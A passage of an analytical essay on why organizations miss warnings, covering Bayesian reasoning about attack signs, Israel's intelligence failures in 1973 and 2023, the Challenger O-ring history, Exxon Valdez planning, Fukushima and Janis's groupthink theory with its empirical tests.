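Suppose an intelligence office receives 100,000 reports of a coming attack, and 1 in 10,000 is real. That makes 10 real reports and 99,990 false ones. Suppose also that a particular sign, such as warships going silent on the radio, appears in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. It will turn up in 9 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. The probability that a report with the sign is real is therefore

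(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.18%.

The sign is a good one, since it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. It looks weak because real attacks are so rare.

Even a 0.18% chance of attack can justify a precaution. If the precaution would fully prevent the loss, it is worth taking when the loss is more than about 556 times its cost. For an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, a $1 million alert is worth ordering, but a $10 million mobilization is not. This is consistent with Wohlstetter's advice that governments prepare a more selective range of responses, so that they could match an ambiguous warning with a modest step.

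But an office that followed the rule correctly would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Schelling includes among the causes of surprise the alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. The political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who retired in 1950 after 47 years. The researcher reputedly said he "was only wrong twice" in rejecting the predictions of war that worried colleagues brought him every year.

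More signs help if they are independent. A second sign as good as the first would raise the probability to about 3%, a third to 37% and a fourth to 91%. The analyst can therefore learn a lot by waiting, but may then warn too late. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the choice between warning and waiting, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. In their model, the decision to warn depends partly on how fast the analyst thinks the crisis is moving.

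Warning signs often share a cause. If the enemy is holding an exercise, that alone could explain the troop movements, the radio traffic and the canceled leave, so the second and third signs add almost nothing to the first. The analyst's starting estimate also matters. Three independent signs that raise one analyst's estimate of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 37% will leave a colleague who started at one in a million below 1%. An analyst who starts out certain that no attack is coming will not change that view, however many signs arrive.

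### Israel's "conception" in 1973

On October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and began a war that killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could offset Israel's air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry after the war, concentrated on this assumption, which Israelis call the "conception."

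The conception rested on excellent sources, and events had seemed to confirm it several times. But in 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a smaller war. He planned to take a limited part of the Sinai Peninsula, protected by the air defenses he already had, and use the gain to start negotiations. Israeli military intelligence missed the change, although the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later claimed to have reported it.

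Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, asks why Israel misread Arab intentions despite having "ample and accurate information" about Arab military movements. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir several weeks earlier. The Egyptian and Syrian armies had moved to emergency positions, and Egypt had let its soldiers break the Ramadan fast. Analysts passed such reports to Israel's leaders but did not accept them as evidence of preparations for war. They thought much of the activity might instead reflect an Egyptian exercise and Syrian fear of an Israeli attack.

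On the night of October 4, Israel intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, later testified that the news troubled him because he could not clearly explain it, but he kept to his assessment. Ambiguity is a weak excuse here because he admitted that this sign did not fit, although the earlier ones were arguably ambiguous. The leadership called up reserves only after the Mossad's best Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, explicitly warned of war the night before the attack.

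Zeira told the Agranat Commission that his "insurance" against a mistaken assessment was a secret means of collection, apparently a set of battery-powered listening devices in Egypt. He said it would show unambiguously if the conception had failed. Israel ran the devices for only a few hours in the days before the war, and they picked up nothing unusual. Scholars and former officers contend that Zeira refused to use them earlier because he did not expect an attack and did not want to put them at risk. He denied this. If his critics are right, his confidence in the conception stopped him from collecting evidence that could have refuted it.

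In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that Zeira and Yona Bandman, the head of his Egyptian desk, had a strong need for closure, which is the desire for almost any definite answer over continued uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure tend to settle on an answer early and then resist reopening the question. In their view, this explains why two capable officers held on to the conception for so long.

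Some evidence supports them. The intelligence chiefs of the navy and the Northern Command thought war was coming, as did several officers inside military intelligence, so the noise was not too great for people in the same military to read the signs correctly. The navy and the Northern Command had seen less of the secret material than Zeira's analysts, which may have helped because they relied less on the sources behind the conception.

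However, historians cannot give officers from 1973 psychological tests, so the diagnosis has to rest largely on how Zeira and Bandman behaved, which is also what it is supposed to explain. INSS's *Sudden attack* (2022), a review of a book in which Bar-Joseph blames most such surprises on one or two people, objects that this turns history into a story about one person who was right all along and another who misled everyone else. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *No End to National Security Surprises* goes further, publishing revisionist essays that question whether the conception caused the surprise at all.

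The record from earlier in 1973 supports the reviewer. In a note to his article on intelligence failure, Betts reports that Israeli commanders considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. No attack came in May, and someone judging Zeira's temperament that summer might have called him steady. The intelligence officers had been right, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, who had been wrong, complained after the May episode that he could no longer argue with them effectively.

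False alarms are also hard to identify. Shlaim pointed out that if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels because he has lost the element of surprise, the successful warning will look like a mistake. Grabo similarly argues in *Warning Intelligence* that successes go unnoticed in the historical record because nobody can prove that a warning prevented anything.

### Betts on why failures are inevitable

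In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued from cases like these that organizational reform cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. In his view, the usual remedies either require time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones.

Letting rival experts argue in front of a decision maker is one such remedy. Betts replied that giving every side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones, and a leader who is not an expert struggles to choose between them. Leaders are also short of time. Betts was briefly a junior staff member of the National Security Council, and even he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

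Correcting one error can also encourage the opposite one. According to Betts, officials in 1973 disregarded raw warning signs because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision makers contributed to the failure by preferring the latest raw reports to finished analysis. A rule to trust raw reports would have helped in 1973 but hurt in the Cyprus crisis.

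Betts's best evidence is in a footnote on six reforms that Israelis proposed after the 1973 war, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. He matched each one with something the United States had already done, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was not the target and had less reason to watch the border, but it suggests that the missing institutions were not the reason Israel failed to predict the war.

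Betts's critics accept much of this. In a book discussed in ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott share his doubts about reorganization, but they stress that leaders differ. They compare failures and successes within the same war and ask whether leaders learned from the first surprise. If some do, a government could reduce its failures by choosing people who learn and removing those who don't, even if reorganization wouldn't help. Betts also blamed leaders' psychology more than analysts' mistakes, so they disagree mostly about whether anything can be done.

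Zegart's count of intelligence reforms suggests another reply to Betts's claim that intelligence failure is inevitable. American agencies and Congress had fully adopted so few of the reforms before 9/11 that the attack is weak evidence about whether reforms work. Betts's claim also applies only to failure in general. He did not show that every failure was unavoidable or that the rate could not fall. Wohlstetter had already taken the more useful position that nobody can guarantee foresight but governments can improve their chances of acting in time.

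### October 7, 2023

Among the reforms Israel adopted after the 1973 war was a military intelligence department that argues against prevailing assessments. Israelis usually call it the "devil's advocate." *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts a largely unknown attempt by American agencies to create a similar program. The Israeli department was still operating in early 2023. On October 7 of that year, the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the border from Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

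As early as 2018, Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, learned of a Hamas plan to invade but did not consider it a realistic threat, according to an internal inquiry described by Michigan Public (2025). In May 2022, military intelligence obtained a much more detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall." Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build rather than an attack it was about to launch.

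That reading had some basis, since armies write many plans they never carry out. But Hamas was also practicing takeovers of Israeli communities and bases. Only two or three relatively junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, a sergeant identified as "V.," emailed senior intelligence officers that "it is no longer a plan only on paper," according to an IDA study.

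The Israeli army's inquiries into the October 2023 attack mostly describe officers who held on to a belief despite evidence against it. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* summarizes the main investigations, which the army released in February 2025. Officers assumed that Hamas did not want a large war and would not start one without warning. The Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an incursion by about 70 attackers, but about 5,000 came. The investigators counted at least 10 warning signs over two years, none of which led military intelligence to reassess its assumptions. Three of the six main findings listed by the Center for Israel Education (2025) repeat the Agranat Commission's findings on the 1973 war.

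The General Staff focused on Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets, thousands of which could reach Tel Aviv, and most intelligence resources went to that threat. This focus is close to what Schelling meant by attention to a danger that is familiar rather than likely. A conference summary from November 2022 devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid," not an invasion.

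Some failures were simpler lapses in communication. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, heard of "Jericho Wall" only after the war had begun, although he had led military intelligence and the Southern Command. Some senior officers who did read the plan never learned that its core dated from 2018, though telling them would have taken almost no effort. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynetnews that if senior commanders had known, the Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border and received them.

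The investigators also concluded that there had been no systematic effort to challenge the prevailing view. That is slightly too strong, because in the last weeks before the attack the army set up red teams to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September 2023, the teams reported that Hamas's leader was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate, which was close to what the regular analysts already thought. The teams' next deadline was in November, after the attack. This supports Betts's argument, since Israel had an institution for dissent and also commissioned the red teams, and neither changed the belief. But it is only one case, and nobody can count the mistakes that the devil's advocate prevented in the previous fifty years.

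The evidence about 2023 is also less complete than the evidence about 1973. A committee that reviewed the army's investigations, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, found that they had not adequately covered the handling of "Jericho Wall," as Israel National News reports. Fabian (2025), in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*, describes the appointment of a further panel under another retired general, Roni Numa. The chief of staff who appointed it, Eyal Zamir, had himself led the Southern Command when Israel first uncovered the plan, The Jerusalem Post notes, and its mandate does not extend to politicians. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission like Agranat's. Critics of the government warned that the delay made lost evidence and confused testimony more likely, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what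 failures led to October 7 rampage?*

Noise is a better explanation for why Israel did not foresee the date of the attack. The February 2025 investigations concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, detected any sign of the attack in advance. The sergeant's warnings don't contradict this, because they were about what Hamas was able and determined to do, not when it would attack. On the last night, there were signs that Hamas was preparing to launch rockets, and its fighters disappeared into tunnels, but either could have meant a drill or fear of an Israeli strike.

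Even so, Yaron Finkelman had thought about those explanations beforehand. In July 2022, as a senior operations officer, he ordered preparations for war based on "Jericho Wall," but nobody acted on the order. He also concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised the attack as a drill or if Israel misread the reason for Hamas's heightened alert. By October 2023, he headed the Southern Command. Zitun cites a report by the journalist Ronen Bergman that Finkelman took part in a telephone assessment at 3 a.m. on October 7, before the attack began at 6:29, and made both mistakes about Hamas's alert.

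## Studies of how organizations normalize danger

The beliefs that misled Israeli officers in the early hours of October 7 had taken years to form. Sociologists who study disasters concentrate on the years in which such beliefs develop. They use memos, test results and minutes from an organization's ordinary work to reconstruct how a danger looked to the people dealing with it at the time.

### Turner's incubation period

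The British sociologist Barry Turner called these years the incubation period in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) describes the six stages of his model. At first, an organization holds accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions to match. In the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people don't notice them or misread them. An incident then exposes the gap in the defenses. The disaster follows, then rescue, and finally a revision of beliefs and rules.

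Turner developed the model from public inquiries into three disasters, including the one at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966. Local people had complained about the danger beforehand, and Turner listed disregard for outsiders' complaints among the reasons warning signs go unnoticed. He also blamed rigid beliefs, poor handling of information, out-of-date safety rules and a reluctance to fear the worst. Sometimes people concentrate on one problem, which Turner called a decoy, and miss a bigger one. Hamas's rockets arguably worked as a decoy for Israel's General Staff.

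Turner thought that organizations coordinate their decision makers partly by persuading them all to neglect the same considerations. If he was right, some blind spots are a by-product of working together, and firing the person who made a mistake will not remove them. But his six-stage model is hard to use before a disaster, because any large organization has events that don't quite fit its beliefs, and managers can't use the model to tell which of those events matter.

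### Damage to the shuttle's seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* how she traced the incubation period of the *Challenger* disaster launch by launch. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and putty shielded them from the heat.

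According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test, pressure had bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close. This could leave the backup ring without a tight fit, but Thiokol's engineers did not think it would cause significant problems. Boosters later began to come back with damaged rings.

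| Launch | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inch, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985, with the joints at 53°F | Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
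| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inch | NASA imposed a "launch constraint," then waived it for six flights in a row |

After the February 1984 flight, engineers had a numerical limit for damage that the original design did not allow. The limit left a margin of only about 5%, and the calculation behind it assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint did not seal and lost nearly twice as much material as the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the Presidential Commission that a leak test before launch had been too weak to reveal the bad ring, and that later nozzles got a stronger test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should also have doubted it for the field joints, which connect the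 booster's segments.

The leak test added to the problem because it could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 88%. Engineers at both organizations knew about the connection but accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings would pass the test.

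Each damaged booster was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. NASA's staff took the safe returns as support for their analysis, but 24 successes are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 25 on every flight, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time.

### Rule-breaking or routine

The press and the public took the official findings to mean that managers under pressure to launch on time had knowingly broken rules and ignored their engineers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center that managed the boosters, says the finding was that managers knew, or had reason to know, that the joints were hazardous. That accusation, unlike the first, does not make the accident a case of misconduct.

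Vaughan started with the explanation that misconduct was to blame, because she wanted an example of wrongdoing by an organization that did not seek profit. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations in depth and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

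Outsiders could misunderstand those rules. Members of the Presidential Commission, for example, thought that waiving a launch constraint meant ignoring it. According to Vaughan, a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once the review was complete. Similarly, the physicist Richard Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA's procedures required engineers to judge the risks that remained after they had done all they could.

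Vaughan called the process she found "the normalization of deviance," and her 1996 book popularized the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers first treated damage to a ring as a sign of danger. They then analyzed the damage and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and after the next successful flight their decision became a precedent. Over time they accepted more and more erosion. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had made these risk assessments themselves.

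Vaughan argues that budget and schedule pressure had become so ordinary that both engineers and managers took compromises for granted. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. A failed parachute meant that the booster sank, which was expensive, while eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. Higher levels of review also received less information. The lowest level had thick packages of charts and a day of argument, while the top level had two pages and ten minutes.

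Vaughan's account works less well for the last months before the Challenger launch. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a "catastrophe." Vaughan thinks the word was milder than it sounds because it was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. But in passages that the Presidential Commission reproduced, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and called the earlier policy of flying without fear of failure a mistake. Those passages are hard to read as routine paperwork. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal team's slow progress with the word "HELP!"

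Vaughan's corrections of the official account also need some revision. She objects that it said a 1977 memo by the NASA engineer Leon Ray called the design unacceptable, when Ray had written that making "no change" was unacceptable. But the Presidential Commission also quoted a January 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by his superior, that called Thiokol's view that the design was adequate "completely unacceptable." And NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to the level of management above Mulloy's, but apparently no one did.

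Still, Vaughan argues convincingly that managers had not spent years overriding their engineers, since the two groups agreed for most of that time. Stricter enforcement would be a sensible response to rule-breaking, but it would have done little to prevent decisions that followed the rules.

### The teleconference

On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol engineers, who insisted that this was far below any temperature they had data for. That evening, on a conference call linking Utah, Alabama and Florida, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

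NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's staff left the call to discuss it. There, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation, although the engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's center in Alabama, admitted he had decided not to pass the concern to the next level. The Presidential Commission thought the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts.

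The engineers also had trouble arguing against their own earlier work. Boisjoly testified to the Presidential Commission that he had copied his main chart word for word from an earlier presentation in Washington. The chart he now used to argue for a delay summarized his worries about the joint, but it also gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

Vaughan reconstructed the call from interviews of all 34 participants. She concluded that they treated the cold as they had treated earlier anomalies, so conformity explains the outcome better than misconduct does. Fifteen working engineers took part, but she found that investigators had called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify. Groupthink readings of the call emphasize the wish for agreement, but rank mattered too. One engineer said afterward that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was not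 "of that grade structure." When Vaughan sent Boisjoly her draft, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection is fair, because an explanation that covers everyone on the call does not easily account for those who argued hard for a delay.

A simple table might have helped the engineers more than anything else. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, but left out the undamaged flights, and saw no pattern. Since the stronger leak test also caused damage, the fairest comparison is among the 15 flights whose field joints had received it. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in those joints, compared with two of the eleven warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the six damaged ones only about 1% of the time. The latest of the four had flown sixteen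 days before *Challenger*, so engineers may not have finished inspecting it, but leaving it out raises the figure only to about 3%. Both sides had imagined that cold could be dangerous, but they lacked this analysis, which someone could have done by hand that evening.

### How often the same routines end harmlessly

Vaughan had enough documents to follow a belief as it formed over nearly a decade, which an inquiry with three months could not do. But one disaster is not enough to estimate how often the same routine goes wrong. Engineers also accepted anomalies in other parts of the shuttle, and none of those had destroyed a shuttle by January 1986. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after foam debris struck it, and Vaughan found a similar history of early warning signs that people had misread. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were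 comfortable with it." Two such losses are good evidence that the process was dangerous at NASA, but estimating how dangerous would also require a count of all the anomalies that engineers accepted and that did no harm.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted by Bills and colleagues, raised the same problem of selection by outcome about accident investigations in general. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which she treats as her "negative case," a system that mostly gets things right (Vaughan 2024). Comparing it with the shuttle program helps, but the two differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate what keeps air traffic control safe.

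### Clarke's fantasy documents

Some organizations write plans for a disaster and still fail to prepare for it. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have almost no chance of working and serve as symbols of control. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes them as a way of reassuring people that an organization can handle an emergency.

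One of his cases began on March 24, 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, reports on ten days of interviews there. Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, had a 248-page response plan. Its planners had objected to including a large spill, but state regulators insisted, so the plan described one of 200,000 barrels. The planners had therefore considered a spill of roughly the size that occurred.

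The planners had considered little that could go wrong after a spill. For the large spill, they assumed calm seas, good visibility, perfect communication and winds of 5 knots, lighter than in their scenario for a spill one-fiftieth the size. They expected only 5% of the oil to remain in the environment. When the spill happened, workers had unloaded the floating barriers from the only barge that could carry them, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, 70-mile-an-hour winds made it unsafe to approach the ship.

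Clarke doubts that greed explains the plan, because the state regulators had approved it too. He blames a "disqualification heuristic," a habit of filtering out evidence of danger and emphasizing reassuring evidence, such as twelve years without a major accident. A spill was unlikely on any one voyage, but the risk accumulated over many voyages. If the chance of a major spill were 1 in 10,000 per voyage, the chance of at least one over 10,000 voyages would be 63%.

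Clarke concedes that nobody could have responded in the worst weather. An honest plan would have said so, and would have strengthened the case for spending more to keep tankers off the reefs. But such a plan was unpalatable because it meant admitting that the companies could not clean up a large spill.

After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Grist (2010) reported that Clarke applies the term "fantasy documents" to most corporate contingency plans. Nobody can establish how common such documents are by looking only at plans that failed. But hindsight is less of a problem here than in most studies of disasters, because before any oil spilled, an auditor could have compared the dispersant in storage with the amount a spill would require.

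### Fukushima

The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had an even more specific warning. In 2002, a government research body concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast there. TEPCO's engineers applied this finding to the plant in 2008 and estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site. The original design allowed for 3.1 meters, which TEPCO raised to 5.7 meters in 2002 and 6.1 meters in 2009. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 meters above sea level.

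TEPCO's managers doubted the earthquake scenario. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method, and they put off protective work in the meantime. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 meters flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water knocked out emergency generators and electrical panels, many of them in basements, and three reactors melted down.

Asking for a review was reasonable, but a review is only useful if it ends in time to affect the decision. Nearly three years later, TEPCO had still built nothing. Its managers could also have waterproofed the rooms that held the backup power equipment, which would have cost much less than a seawall.

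The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament set up, called the accident "manmade" in its 2012 report and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulators also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave it no specific instructions. They were so committed to the idea that nuclear plants were safe that they were reluctant to make new rules, which would have implied that existing plants were not safe enough.

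Acting on the 2008 estimate might not have prevented the accident. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees because the tsunami was much larger than predicted and would probably have flooded the plant even if the government had ordered a seawall. That argument applies less to waterproofing, which would have protected equipment even if water got over the wall.

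The belief in safety also cannot fully explain what happened. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which another company ran under the same regulators, was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 meters. But it shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 meters above the sea.

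## Groupthink and what group experiments show

The routines that make a danger look normal build up over years, but a few people in a meeting often make the final decision. Groupthink is the best-known theory of how such meetings go wrong. The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory in 1971. Janis's *Groupthink* starts with a question President John F. Kennedy asked after approving a disastrous invasion of Cuba: "How could we have been so stupid?"

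### Janis's theory

Janis used the term groupthink for a drive for agreement in close groups. He thought that members absorb the group's norms and suppress their doubts without deciding to, rather than out of fear of being punished for speaking up. In his view, people in close groups feel freer to speak. Of the four stages of dismissal, he was mainly describing a failure to believe.

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay out the full theory as a causal chain:

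1. **Conditions.** The group is cohesive, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. It is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no methodical procedure for making decisions, and its members share a background and ideology. It is also under stress, from an outside threat or from recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.
2. **Symptoms.** Members feel invulnerable, believe in their own morality, explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of opponents. They censor themselves, mistake silence for unanimity and put pressure on dissenters. Some become "mindguards," who keep unwelcome information from the group.
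3. **Defects.** The group surveys too few alternatives and objectives. It does not reexamine its preferred choice or the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favors whatever supports its plan and prepares for no setbacks.
4. **Outcome.** The decision is less likely to succeed.

Janis derived the idea of groupthink from four American fiascoes: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the 1950 decision to advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up as another example of groupthink. His evidence on Pearl Harbor includes a joke Admiral Kimmel made when his intelligence chief said he had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, just outside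 Honolulu, without the chief knowing.

### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces quickly defeated them. The plan assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade, and that he could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade. According to Janis, none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions.

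Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent President Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk a memo with strong objections but said little in the meetings. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told him not to push the matter further. Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president asked more skeptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately. When he called for votes at the most important meeting, he skipped Schlesinger.

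Schlesinger is Janis's best witness, but his account doesn't fit the theory well, because he always believed the plan was bad and only failed to speak up. The psychologist Clark McCauley reread Janis's cases in 1989 and found such public agreement without private acceptance in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

Janis also wrote without the CIA's own postmortem, which stayed secret until the late 1990s. In that report, summarized by the National Security Archive (2026), inspector general Lyman Kirkpatrick concluded that the plan depended on the landing setting off an uprising, although the CIA had "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans in significant numbers would join. He also found that CIA officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. The office of Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, disputed this. If Kirkpatrick was right, even a frank discussion would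 have started from misleading information. But a frank group might have asked what evidence there was for an uprising, so Kennedy's advisers may still have been at fault.

In October 1962, nearly the same people met to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Janis credited their better performance to changes Kennedy had made in how the group worked, and he based many of his recommendations on the practices of this group and the Marshall Plan group. He recommended, for example, that leaders hold back their own preferences and ask every member to be a critic. According to an account of Janis's work from Western Oregon University, Secretary of State George Marshall revealed so little of his own views that George Kennan, who led the planning for European aid, learned from a newspaper that Marshall had accepted his recommendations.

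The two Cuban crises make an attractive comparison because the group's membership barely changed, but McCauley argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. He classified the first, a quick agreement on a tough military response, as groupthink. The group debated carefully only in the second, when it chose a naval blockade as the form of that response. Qureshi (2026) goes further in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, arguing that the group wrongly assumed the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, and that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser because he favored a peaceful settlement. If she is right, Janis's model of good deliberation had some of the same symptoms as his fiascoes, and its good outcome may have made the process look better than it was.

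### Tests on historical cases

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested part of the theory in 1979 by analyzing leaders' public statements in five of Janis's cases. Leaders in the three groupthink cases spoke about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than leaders in the two successes, as Janis would have predicted. But they were not more negative about their opponents. Public statements are an indirect measure of private deliberation, since a president seeking support for a war has reason to simplify even if his advisers deliberated well.

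Tetlock and Peterson (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, later ran a more ambitious test with three colleagues on ten cases: Janis's seven and three that he had suggested as candidates. Coders read historical accounts of each decision and sorted a fixed set of statements about the group by how well they fit. The researchers then compared each pattern with an "ideal" groupthink group and an "ideal" vigilant one. The results matched Janis's classification of his seven cases. Among the three candidates, Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany fit groupthink, but President Ford's rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* and President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not.

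Hindsight may have biased the histories that the coders used. But the coders did not classify the Iranian rescue as groupthink, even though it also failed, so their coding did not simply follow outcomes. The rescue also shows that a careful group can still choose a plan that fails.

The same project estimated how strongly each part of the theory was linked to the next. Faults in structure and procedure were strongly linked to the search for agreement, that search to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to the search for agreement. Ten cases are few for a model with this many parts, so the pattern is more useful than the exact estimates.

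McCauley's count supports the same conclusion. All eight decisions he examined involved cohesive groups facing an outside threat, so neither condition could distinguish the six groupthink decisions from the two good ones. Six other conditions could, and they were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions (58%) and 5 times out of 12 in the good ones (42%). Without Watergate, which had all six, the first figure falls to 50%. McCauley thought the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promotes one option, and members who are too alike.

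Some of the other case evidence is weaker. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes Esser's earlier study of the *Challenger* launch. He and a colleague coded 88 statements from the Presidential Commission's report and found that twice as many supported elements of groupthink as contradicted them. The ratio rose in the last 24 hours before the launch. But as Aldag and Fuller objected, no statement concerned the group's cohesion, and any group converges as it approaches a decision.

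### Tests in the laboratory

In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers tested how leadership and friendship affect group decisions. Teams of students played school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams were friends and others were strangers. Flowers trained half the leaders to press for their own solution and the rest to encourage discussion. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

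In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, students decided the order in which to lay off six employees. Contrary to Janis's prediction, students who had not worked together before censored themselves more than those who had. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private. Like Schlesinger, they went along with the leader without coming to share the leader's view.

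Esser's review covers eleven laboratory studies as well as the historical work:

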